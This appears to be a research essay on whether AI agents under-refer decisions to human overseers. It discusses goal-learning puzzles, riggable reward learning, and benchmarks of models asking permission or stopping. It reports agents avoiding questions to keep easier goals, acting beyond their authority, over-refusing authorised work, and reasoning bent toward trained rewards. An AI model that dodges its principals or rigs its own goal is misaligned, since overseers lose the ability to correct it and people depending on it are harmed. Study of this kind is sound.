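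In the sophisticated version, the agent uses the corrected calculation and has also worked out that the programmer would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't, its values stay evenly split and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so again it doesn't ask. The correction doesn't help because it only changed how the agent values what it does after hearing an answer. The agent's values still change when it hears the answer but not when it predicts it, a fault Armstrong likens to plausible deniability.

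The agent has a stake in not asking, although no developer gave it one. Asking carries no penalty, but the agent avoids it because the expected answer would give it a goal that is harder to score well on. If cakes had been the easy option, the agent would have given up some value to have "cake" confirmed. A charity assistant of this type would refer cases when it expected the trustees to choose whatever was easiest for it, and decide cases itself when it expected them to choose something harder. The trustees would approve almost everything they saw and might conclude that the assistant hardly needed them.

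### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's remedy starts from a rule about ordinary beliefs. Someone who expects tomorrow's forecast to raise their estimate of the chance of rain should raise the estimate today. A forecast can move the estimate a long way, but the expected movement is zero. He calls the equivalent rule for values "conservation of expected ethics":

E[P(*C*(*u*) | *a*)] = P(*C*(*u*))

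*C*(*u*) means that *u* is the correct set of values, and *a* is any action the agent could take, including not asking. The agent's current confidence in *u* must equal the confidence it expects to have after *a*. An agent that has no idea what the programmer will say meets this condition, because asking is equally likely to move its confidence in cake from 0.5 to 1 or to 0, which averages 0.5. The agent that foresees "cake" violates the condition, because its confidence would rise to 1 if it asked and stay at 0.5 if it didn't. To meet the condition, it would already have to value only cake. It would then bake one whether it asked or not, so it would gain nothing by staying ignorant.

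This condition is not quite enough, because some statements combine facts with values. Suppose the agent is evenly split on whether cake or death is good. It can make either three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier to make before it has to choose. If it remains evenly split, it will make three of the easy option, with an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the good option is whichever one is hard. After hearing this, the agent would make one of the hard option, worth 1, so it prefers not to hear the statement. Yet the statement meets the condition, because it favours neither cake nor death overall and leaves the agent's average confidence in each at 0.5.

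Armstrong therefore extends the condition to hold given any fact *h*:

E[P(*C*(*u*) | *h*, *a*)] = P(*C*(*u*) | *h*)

If *h* is "cake is easy", then asking would lower the agent's confidence in cake to 0, while not asking would leave it at 0.5. The extended condition rules this out. An agent that knows what the source would say must already believe that, if cake is easy, death is good. In the charity example, the equivalent would be a trustee known to favour whichever applicant needs the most paperwork. Even without knowing in advance whether that is the family or the pensioner, the assistant can tell that asking will mean more work.

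An agent that met the extended condition and judged its future actions by its future values would never avoid asking about values when asking took no time or resources. Its only reason to ask would be to make better decisions. Armstrong says that it isn't clear how to design such an agent and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. In its example, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, while being a doctor brings only 1 if medicine is.

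Suppose the child knows its mother would say "banker" and its father would say "doctor". It can then choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with, and unriggable if they can't.

They call a process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control. This would be true if the parents were certain to agree, even if the child didn't know what their answer would be. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. If each parent were equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child couldn't change the odds by choosing which parent to ask, but that choice would still determine the goal whenever the parents disagreed.

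They also trained simple simulated agents to act out versions of the story on a small grid, where each move cost 0.1. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent's model of its situation included this. The agent did not ask, so it remained evenly split and went straight for the banker's money. By its own calculation it earned 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, but judged by what its parents wanted, it earned −0.1. An agent that treated the mother's answer as a settled fact went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9.

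The same flaw can make an agent ask needless questions. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the flawed agent still walked over to hear her say it before collecting the money. It earned 9.5, but would have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money. Armstrong and colleagues prove more generally that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of the goals would make the agent accept a guaranteed loss on all of them.

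Like the parents, the charity's trustees disagree, so an assistant that knows the duty rota can choose the answer it gets by choosing when to send the question. It could therefore steer the result even if it referred every contested case. The trustees could prevent this by specifying which answer counts, such as a vote of the full board, just as the better-behaved agent on the grid took its goal from the mother alone.

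### Evidence about a goal, or an event that sets it

The results for and against asking assume different things about what an answer does. In the off-switch game, *U* is fixed before anyone asks, and the human's decision is evidence about it. Avoiding that evidence doesn't change *U*, so the agent can't gain by avoiding it. In cake or death, the programmer's answer sets the agent's goal, so the agent can keep a more convenient goal by preventing the answer.

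The wording of an instruction can decide whether an agent can only learn its goal or can also influence it. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to pursue whatever goal someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. That goal is fixed, so the agent can only find out what it is. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write its own goal. The goal is fixed again if the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. Armstrong and colleagues show that a similar change can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

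A supporter of the off-switch game can reply that sensible designers would choose the fixed version anyway, by modelling people's preferences as the cause of what they say. A reader's comment under *Cake, or death!* similarly suggests that the sophisticated puzzle seems to disappear if the agent's description of a possible world includes what the programmer would say if asked. Armstrong and colleagues reply, in effect, that this is hard to arrange. A process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, and to make one uninfluenceable, designers must settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Developers who reward an assistant for a trustee's approval are rewarding what she says, and the assistant can influence that by choosing what to send her and when.

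Armstrong also proposes an agent that lets an answer set its goal but gains nothing by preventing it. When the agent switches from goal *u* to goal *v*, its objective becomes

*v* − E[*v*] + E[*u*]

where E[*v*] is what it expects to score on the new goal and E[*u*] is what it would have expected had it kept the old one. Suppose it expects 3 from causing deaths and is about to receive an instruction to value cakes, on which it expects only 1. The adjustment adds 2, so its expected total is 3 either way. It pursues deaths wholeheartedly until the instruction arrives and cakes afterwards.

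This indifference is one of several remedies, and it has side effects. The agent has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its goals, and it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain on its current goal. It also has no reason to ask. An indifferent assistant wouldn't avoid the trustees, but if referring a decision brought even a slight disadvantage to itself, it would contact them only when their answer helped with its current goal.

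The evidence view is harder to apply to contested questions, because there may be no fixed fact for the answer to reveal. The off-switch game has one human with one set of preferences. The five trustees have not agreed on how to rank need against waiting time, so their decision would set the charity's policy rather than report an existing one. The developers could define the fixed fact as the vote the full board would take if asked. An assistant that could predict that vote would then gain nothing by avoiding the question or by asking it, so the dissenting trustees would still go unheard.

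## How often AI agents ask, and how they respond when asking costs more

The off-switch game and the cake-or-death puzzle describe idealised agents. Researchers have also measured how often existing AI agents ask, and whether they ask less when the penalty for asking is higher. Neither measurement can replace the other. An agent may refer too little because it overlooks that a decision belongs to someone else, even with no reward at stake. An agent that asks less as the penalty rises may only be doing what its principal would want.

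### Judging an action and carrying it out

Each of the 156 scenarios in Pochampally's DelegationBench gives a user's instruction, some context and a proposed action, such as deleting a file. Three annotators and ten models from five families chose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Each model judged every scenario five times. At least two annotators agreed on a response in 149 scenarios, choosing to act in 69 and to ask permission in 71.

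This table's first two columns of figures compare the models with those majorities. The last two show how often each model asked the user in 48 of the scenarios, first when judging the proposed action and then when carrying out the task.

| Model | Acted where annotators would not | Held back where annotators would act | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% | 47.5% | 4.2% |
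| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 23.5% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

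Judged against the annotators' choices, most of the models refer too little. Nine of the ten erred more often by acting than by holding back. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, acted in about 44 of the 80 scenarios where the annotators would have held back, and held back in about 13 of the 69 where they would have acted.

The standard is not strong, because it rests on the judgments of three computer science students who often disagreed. Their agreement on whether to act at all was 0.543, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Using a different annotator as the reference moved Claude Sonnet 5's score by up to 25.3 percentage points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Pochampally also wrote the scenarios instead of sampling them from real use, so the rates don't show how often deployed agents make either mistake.

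The models were more cautious than the annotators about actions the user hadn't asked for. Twelve pairs of scenarios differ only in whether the user asked for the action. In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting, and the user has told the agent either to move it to 3 pm or just to review the calendar for conflicts. When the user hadn't asked for the action, every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points, while the annotators' share of votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. A general reluctance to refer decisions to humans would not produce that result.

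All ten models asked less often when they had to do the task with simulated tools than they had when judging, even though they could always put a question to the user. This looks like better evidence for the conflict-of-interest argument. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had agreed with the annotators more than any other model, and its rate of asking fell the most, from 47.5% to 4.2%. Requests for permission alone may have fallen even further, because only 120 of the 227 questions that Pochampally followed up were plain requests for permission. The others offered an alternative, asked about timing or included a request for information.

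Pochampally warns that the comparison does not identify the cause. A model doing the task never sees the proposed action, so it has to construct its own, and it answers in a different format. Nobody mentions permission to it, whereas the judging test listed asking as an option, which may have served as a reminder. A model told to review the calendar might also report the conflicts and stop, leaving nothing to ask permission for.

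Wording also had large effects. Pochampally gave the models the same 48 judgements in five equivalent formats, and the rate of acting varied by anywhere from 4.2 points (Claude Opus 4.8) to 52.5 points (GPT-OSS-20B). For four of the ten models, this variation was larger than the drop in asking when acting. Still, all ten models asked less when acting, which would be unlikely if the change of setting had no consistent effect.

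Neither test penalized the models for asking. They may have asked less when they had a task to finish because training had rewarded them for finishing tasks, but the missing reminder might explain this equally well.

The models can follow a rule about when to ask. Pochampally gave three of them cases in which a written policy determined whether to ask. Their scores, which average accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, ranged from 97.3% to 100%, and all six errors were needless questions. They also chose correctly at all 17 decision points adapted from a test of retail customer service. So the failures arise when the agent has to judge for itself whether to ask, which is also when the conflict-of-interest argument applies.

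However, DelegationBench is about permission rather than contested questions, and comes closest to the latter in the 70 scenarios on which the annotators split two to one. The models gave the same answer in all five trials on 80.7% of these scenarios, compared with 78.2% of those where the annotators were unanimous, so their consistency did not show where people disagreed.

### Other counts of asking and stopping

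Pochampally's review of related tests suggests that the contrast between judging and acting also appears outside DelegationBench. In SteerBench-Work, models judged actions shown to them, and they wrongly held back authorised work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work. In AuthorizationBench, agents do the work themselves, in 286 tasks built from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. According to Pochampally, these agents acted without authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and those that asked the user first did so less often. They also overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. These results show that agents sometimes fail to ask, but not whether they also ask too much, because AuthorizationBench counts only overreach.

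Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, count both kinds of error using 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and stop on the other. In one task that calls for stopping, the agent has to write a briefing from an approved document, but the version is listed as 2024 in the file and 2025 in the official register. An agent earns credit for a pair only by getting both tasks right. An agent that acted at random with probability *p* would succeed on *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs, at most 25%. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5%, and 13 models succeeded on fewer than half.

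A low score on this test doesn't show that an agent refers too few decisions to humans. An agent can fail a pair of tasks by stopping on the one where it should act, and it can pass the other by refusing outright instead of asking. The reasons for stopping are also mostly missing parameters, failed tools and contradictory instructions or evidence, rather than disagreements about values.

Liu and colleagues found a failure that counting questions would miss. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, some agents cancelled the flight, discovered that no suitable seat existed, and only then reported the problem. By then it was too late for the user to decide whether to cancel. Liu and colleagues also found that the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks, so more capable agents won't necessarily be better at holding back.

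*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its Claude models, reports figures on its own staff's use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic attributes the fewer interventions to people giving Claude more autonomy and getting better results. The success rate supports this, but staff would also intervene less if an agent stopped telling them about choices they would have wanted to make. The records might look like a success either way, as in the pensioner's case. The figure also counts people's interventions, not Claude's questions, and Anthropic is reporting on its own product.

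### How likely an error must be before a model refers

To call a referral rate too low, one must first specify what errors and referrals cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) do this in *Act or Escalate?*, using the charity's rule from the economic case. Under that rule, if an error costs four times as much as a referral, a model should refer when its chance of being wrong exceeds 25%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of hotel bookings, loan applications, film ratings and comments on Wikipedia. Each model had to make predictions, such as whether a loan application had succeeded or whether people had labelled a comment toxic. It also received a hint about how reliable its prediction was likely to be. For a loan, the hint might be that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received approval. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its answer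 or pass the decision to a human. They then estimated the chance of error at which each model would refer half the time.

The chance of error at which models referred half the time varied widely. It was 47% for GPT-5-mini, 44% for Qwen3.5-9B, 19% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, 15% for Mistral Small, 9% for GPT-5-nano and 8% for Llama 4 Maverick. On the fitted line, Llama 3.3 and Mixtral 8x7B would refer more than half the time even if their predictions were always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

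Based on these figures, two of the eight models under-refer and six over-refer if an error costs four times as much as a referral. If an error costs 20 times as much, as in the charity's main example, the right threshold is 5%, and six models under-refer while two over-refer. The models had no information about costs in this part of the experiment, so none of them was disobeying an instruction. But a charity that installed one without measuring its threshold could get an assistant that referred almost everything or almost nothing.

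DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hints and inferred how accurate each model believed itself to be from its rate of referral. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but only because it was far too doubtful about some loan applications and far too confident about some comments. A model that avoided referring for some other reason would also look overconfident by this method.

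Telling the models what errors cost changed their behaviour, though not always. The researchers added a sentence saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as passing the decision on, and counted how often each model made the choice that minimised expected cost. For Qwen3.5-9B, the sentence alone raised this rate from 62.0% to 63.9%. Letting the model reason at length made no difference by itself, but combining it with the sentence raised the rate to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 75.8% with the sentence alone, and to 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer.

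The researchers got better results still by training Qwen3.5-9B on examples that multiplied the chance of error by the cost ratio and referred the decision if the result exceeded 1. At a ratio of 4, a 91% hint gives 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model should act, while a 70% hint gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it should refer. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on the film ratings, which the training had left out. Its accuracy fell to about 84% when the researchers removed the hint and it had to come up with its own figure.

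Models can therefore learn to refer at the threshold their principal would choose, but all the losses in this experiment fell on the principal. The model lost nothing by referring, so it had no conflict of interest to overcome. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju reported a fifth set of decisions, moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, only as a side check, because agents don't typically face ethical dilemmas. The main results concern uncertain predictions more than contested questions, although predicting which comments people will call toxic is fairly close to a contested question.

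### A game in which asking helps someone else

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) makes asking costly to the agent. In its Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, which builds on Holmström's theory of hidden effort in teams, two agents must each choose one of several options. Each option has a visible value, but one option, usually the one with the highest value, is secretly unsafe. An agent can't find out which of its own options is unsafe, but it can pay a fee to learn which of the other agent's options is unsafe and then post an anonymous warning.

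An agent that queries also gives up the chance to answer an easy question about its own case, which is worth 0.35. It later earns 0.15 for choosing its best safe option, and another 0.50 if both agents do so. With a fee of *f*, and assuming that agents pass on warnings and heed them, each agent's payoff is:

- Both query: 0.15 + 0.50 − *f* = 0.65 − *f*
- Neither queries: 0.35
- It answers its own question while the other queries: 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50

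The pair does better with two queries than with none as long as the fee is below 0.30. But once the fee exceeds 0.15, each agent does better by leaving the querying to the other. Fees between 0.15 and 0.30 therefore create the conflict of interest, because querying helps the pair but hurts the agent that does it.

Malenfant had models play 45 games at each fee. The table gives the percentage of opportunities in which three of them queried.

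| Fee | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 55.6% |
| 0.10 | 98.9% | 90.0% | 26.7% |
| 0.15 | 98.9% | 86.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.20 | 77.8% | 53.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | 80.0% | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.30 | 70.0% | 45.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.35 | 44.4% | 35.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | 4.4% | 13.3% | 0.0% |

Sol's query rate fell from 98.9% at a fee of 0.15 to 4.4% at 0.40. Most of that drop came above 0.30, where the pair does better without queries. An agent that cared only about the pair would also stop asking at those fees, so this part of the drop is not under-referral. Only the drops between 0.15 and 0.30 fit the conflict-of-interest argument, and in that range Sol still queried at least three-quarters of the time and Opus a little over half.

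Fable's early fall is harder to interpret. Even when queries were free, they seldom led to a warning that the other agent used, and the pair never succeeded at any fee, so Fable lost little by giving up on them. The query rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also fell as the fee rose, from 76.7% to 3.3%, but the model increasingly gave answers that broke the game's format, so the fall does not simply reflect a choice of the other action. The query rate of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra fell unevenly from 48.9% to 24.4%.

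Raising the shared reward made the models ask more often. With the fee fixed at 0.10, increasing the reward for team success from 0 to 1 raised Sol's query rate from 0% to 100%, Opus's from 0% to 93.3% and Fable's from 0% to 64.4%. Group size also affected some models. Opus queried in 90.0% of opportunities in a group of two and 14.7% in a group of ten, while Sol's rate stayed at 96.0%. Team success requires every agent to choose correctly, so one careless member can waste everyone else's fee, and this becomes more likely as the group grows.

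### Asking against the stated payoff

In a second experiment, Malenfant removed the uncertainty about partners by scripting the other agent. The team always succeeded if the model under test made a query and always failed if the model answered its own question. Success was worth 1 to the pair in total, more than the fee and the lost 0.35 combined, so every query benefited the pair. Malenfant then varied the fee and the share *a* of the team's reward that went to the model.

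A query paid the model 0.15 + *a* − *f*, and its own question paid 0.50, so querying was better for the model only when

*a* > 0.35 + *f*

With a fee of 0.10, the model needed a share above 45%, which is the assistant's threshold from the economic case when a wrong decision is certain without a referral and costs the pair 1.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of fee and share. In 1,395 of those decisions, querying lowered the model's own payoff. The last two columns cover decisions where the model's share was 0.05 below or above the boundary.

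| Model | Queried whenever it lowered the model's payoff | Queried just below the boundary | Queried just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 66.9% | 99.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

Sol and Nemotron behaved as the economic argument predicts. In 1,395 opportunities to make a query that would have helped the pair but lowered the agent's own payoff, neither made one. Both switched to querying almost as soon as it raised their own payoff.

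The other three models are evidence against treating the prediction as a general law. Fable queried in 1,366 of the same 1,395 decisions, and Opus in 646. Opus mostly followed its payoff near the boundary, but queried more often when the sacrifice was larger. Both models answered every test question about the payoffs correctly, so they had not misunderstood them. In one typical explanation, Fable noted that its own question paid 0.05 more and added, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." Malenfant acknowledges that such explanations may not reveal what caused the behaviour, but the behaviour itself shows that models don't always refer less when referring lowers their own payoff.

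The results from Sol and Nemotron also don't show that those models are selfish. The prompt told them to maximise their own payoff, so they may just have been following instructions. The charity gives its assistant no such aim, and the assistant may never see the half point that shaped it in training. Training could still have made a model that calculates correctly from a stated payoff quick to refer decisions, or made one that selflessly ignores the payoff reluctant to refer them.

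Fable also behaved very differently in the two experiments. In the full game it had almost stopped querying at a fee of 0.15, but with a scripted partner it queried nearly every time, whatever the fee. One difference is that in the scripted version Fable was told exactly what harm would follow if it didn't query. If that explains the change, its willingness to pay the fee may depend on someone else pointing out the harm. The charity's assistant has to notice for itself that the pensioner will go without.

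A query in the game also differs from a referral to a trustee. It goes to a simulated source that always reveals a true fact about which option is unsafe. No person receives the question, takes until Monday to answer or overrules the agent, and nobody disagrees about the answer. The game therefore tests whether an agent will accept a loss to find something out for another's benefit, which is only part of what the charity needs from its assistant.

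### When optimisation replaces the question

Malenfant also ran an automatic procedure that repeatedly rewrote the models' instructions to raise their score in the game. This is closer to training than stating a payoff in a prompt is, although it doesn't change the models' parameters. With the rewritten instructions, Muse's team success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

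Muse's behaviour changed because of its optimised instructions, not because it had become more selfish. They told it to assume that the option with the highest visible value was unsafe and to choose the next highest. The highest-valued option was always unsafe during the optimisation, so asking would only have added the fee. When Malenfant broke the link between value and danger, the success rate fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. With its original instructions, Muse still queried, and it succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of those games respectively.

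The charity's assistant could similarly learn that its trustees nearly always put need first, and stop asking them. Its score would stay high until the board gained new members or the Friday case arose, and it would then have no current evidence of the change. This can happen even when a referral has the same cost for the agent and the principal, so a fall in referrals during training isn't by itself a sign of a conflict of interest.

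Optimisation didn't always stop Opus from asking questions. Of three sets of rewritten instructions, one had it query at every opportunity and two had it almost never query. All three reached 100% team success, so a score based on results alone could not have distinguished them. When the pattern changed, Opus still succeeded only with the instructions that kept it querying.

Malenfant then tried rewarding useful queries directly. The new procedure gave credit for a query only if, after the fee, it beat the best result available without asking in every version of a case. The versions looked the same but hid different dangers. Muse then queried every time and always succeeded, whichever option was unsafe. But when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one, only 7.3% of its queries improved on what it could have achieved without asking.

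## Whether the cost distorts the estimate or only the decision

An assistant that asks less when asking is more burdensome may still correctly identify which questions are contested. The conflict-of-interest argument is the stronger claim that the assistant comes to judge those questions settled. It might then estimate a 10% chance that the Friday grant is contested, even though two of the five trustees would object.

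The difference matters to anyone else who uses the estimate. Suppose three applications have a 1%, a 15% and a 40% chance of rejection, and the assistant refers none of them. If its estimates are accurate, a trustee can ask for the estimates separately from the decisions, apply the charity's 5% threshold, and review the second and third applications. The assistant's reluctance to refer would then do little damage.

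Some distorted estimates are still useful. If training had divided all three estimates by four, the assistant would report 0.25%, 3.75% and 10%. Trustees who discovered this by checking a sample of cases could lower their threshold to 1.25% and pick out the same two applications. But if training had reduced all three to 1%, no threshold would separate them, and the trustees would have to read every file.

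### Predicting what a judge will award

Billing records can't show what doctors believe, but experimenters can get closer to belief by paying people for accurate answers.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages of evidence about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. In each pair, one student played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. A judge had read the same evidence and awarded $30,560, but the students didn't know that. Before negotiating a settlement, each student guessed the award, and a close guess earned money or points towards a course grade.

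In the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants'. The students had nothing to gain by exaggerating to the researchers, so the two sides seem to have believed different things. They also acted on their guesses at their own expense. Each side lost $5,000 of its simulated winnings for every five minutes without a settlement, yet some pairs in the study never settled. Those pairs' guesses differed by an average of $41,800, compared with $6,562 for the pairs that settled.

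The students' task was fairly close to the assistant's, since they were predicting the verdict of someone with the authority to decide. But each student received a side and a stake in the outcome at the same time. The experiment can't show how much of the bias came from the stake, or whether a larger stake would have produced a larger bias.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. The 1998 experiment supports this. The researchers asked another 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing, and the gap fell to $4,676, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The instructions also warned plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and defendants that awards are often higher, so some students may simply have adjusted their guesses. However, telling people about the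 bias had no effect in earlier experiments, where they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

Judgements of fairness are harder to test in this way. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis, who told participants that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. On average, participants thought fair pay for the ten hours was $35.24 when they imagined having worked them, and $30.29 when someone else had. Equal hourly pay would be $35.71, but no expert could confirm that as the right answer, so researchers can't reward people for reaching it. They can reward people for predicting how others will judge, and an estimate of contestedness is such a prediction.

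### Advisers who try to be impartial

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those hired by the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The cases were hypothetical and the study did not reward accuracy, so the auditors may have been acting as they thought someone in that position would. The result therefore shows that the role changed their decisions, but not necessarily their beliefs about the accounts.

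A second experiment, with 112 people in groups of four, tested belief more directly. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a company, and an adviser to each. The advisers first gave the buyer and seller a report on the company's value, then gave the researchers a private valuation that was supposed to be as impartial as possible. A panel of accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private figure was within $3 million of that.

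The sellers' advisers gave an average private valuation of $17.6 million, and the buyers' advisers gave $9.8 million. The sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their valuation by $0.89 million, and the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap. In a third experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were that close.

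These results support the premise that an interest can distort an estimate, but only if the advisers' private figures were sincere. A $3 bonus gave them little reason to abandon a position they had just taken in front of a client. They had also made a partisan report first, and Moore and colleagues suggest that the arguments for it were still the easiest to recall.

The finding on pay is a problem for the argument from conflict of interest, because it gives no support to the idea that a larger private cost produces a larger distortion. Some advisers received a flat $9, some earned more when their client did better, and others hoped for a payment from the client afterwards. The type of payment had no significant effect on the private valuations. Even advisers on a flat fee favoured their own client, so taking a side was enough to bias them. However, the study had only about nine advisers for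 each combination of side and payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

Moore and colleagues suggest that money gives people an obvious explanation for partisan behaviour, so they have less need to change their beliefs to justify it. Their account assumes that people want to feel consistent, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to hold for a language model. If a score changes a model's estimates, it probably does so through a different mechanism.

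### Choosing not to find out

People can also behave selfishly without forming a false belief, by not learning how their choice affects someone else. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied this with choices about dividing money. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version in which a participant chose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and leaving the stranger $5. Most people who decided alone chose the equal split. When two people decided together, and the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it, each was much more likely to choose the unequal split.

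In another version, participants could avoid learning how their choice would affect the other person. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, explain that this took one click and that finding out was free. Participants chose to remain ignorant and behaved less fairly. Larson and Capra confirmed the result in a double-blind version designed to rule out other explanations.

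These experiments show a change in conduct. Someone who declines to look may still have an accurate belief about the risk of harming the other person. The same is true of the assistant that never looked at its 100 applications but entered the correct average for each.

Not looking is also easier to detect than misjudging. If the assistant never compared the family's application with the pensioner's, its processing record might show that it opened only one file. If it compared them but wrongly concluded that nobody could object, its work would look careful in the record.

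### Reasoning that follows the reward

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can examine the reasoning as well as the answer. Howe and Carroll (2025) used this in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* to study motivated reasoning, which emphasises the reasons for a conclusion chosen in advance and plays down the reasons against it.

Howe and Carroll trained copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on three datasets. The first contained 300 harmful requests, and the model scored higher the more fully it complied. The second contained 288 choices between a guaranteed middling result and a gamble, and the third contained 299 choices between a reward now and a larger one later. For each of the last two datasets, they trained one copy to prefer the first option and another to prefer the second, making five kinds of training in all.

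In each round, the model produced 16 responses to every training question, and Howe and Carroll trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. After ten rounds, the copies usually earned close to the maximum score. The score depended on the model's answer and whether it used the required format, not on the content of its reasoning.

Howe and Carroll then tested the copies on new questions with a list of principles that contradicted the training. A copy trained to take the immediate reward, for instance, was told to favour long-term benefit. As training went on, the copies followed these instructions less often and more often bent them in their reasoning to fit their answers. One copy took an immediate payoff and discounted the later one, reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year". Another justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the anger it caused would help combat racism.

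The two copies trained on gambles, one to be cautious and the other to take risks, each produced strained arguments for the choice it was trained to make. The base model and the dataset were the same, so a built-in preference for either option can't explain both results. This is good evidence that a reward for answers can change the reasoning that leads to them, even when nobody scores the reasoning.

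Howe and Carroll used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to measure motivated reasoning. It read the principles, the user's request and the reasoning, then scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers rated 50 of the same examples, all from one kind of training. The researcher and the model gave the same score in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. When scores of 1 and 2 were grouped together and compared with the rest, agreement beyond chance was 0.802 out of 1.

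The agreement is high, but it doesn't show that either of them could recognise motivated reasoning independently of its conclusion. Both could see when the reasoning was heading for an answer that the principles ruled out, so their scores may partly reflect disobedience, which was also increasing. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

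The wording of the test also encouraged after-the-fact justification. In the main version for the two sets of choices, the prompt asked the model which answer it believed was correct before it worked through the principles. When Howe and Carroll told the copies to apply the principles directly, the copies followed them more often. Motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, but less smoothly.

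Strained reasoning doesn't show that a model's estimate is distorted. Howe and Carroll distinguish reasoning that misreports how a model reached its answer from reasoning in which the model "thinks what it wants to think", and point out that either can occur without the other. They didn't ask the copies to estimate a probability or predict anyone's opinion, so a copy that argued for the immediate payoff might still have predicted correctly, if asked, that most people would read its instructions the other way.

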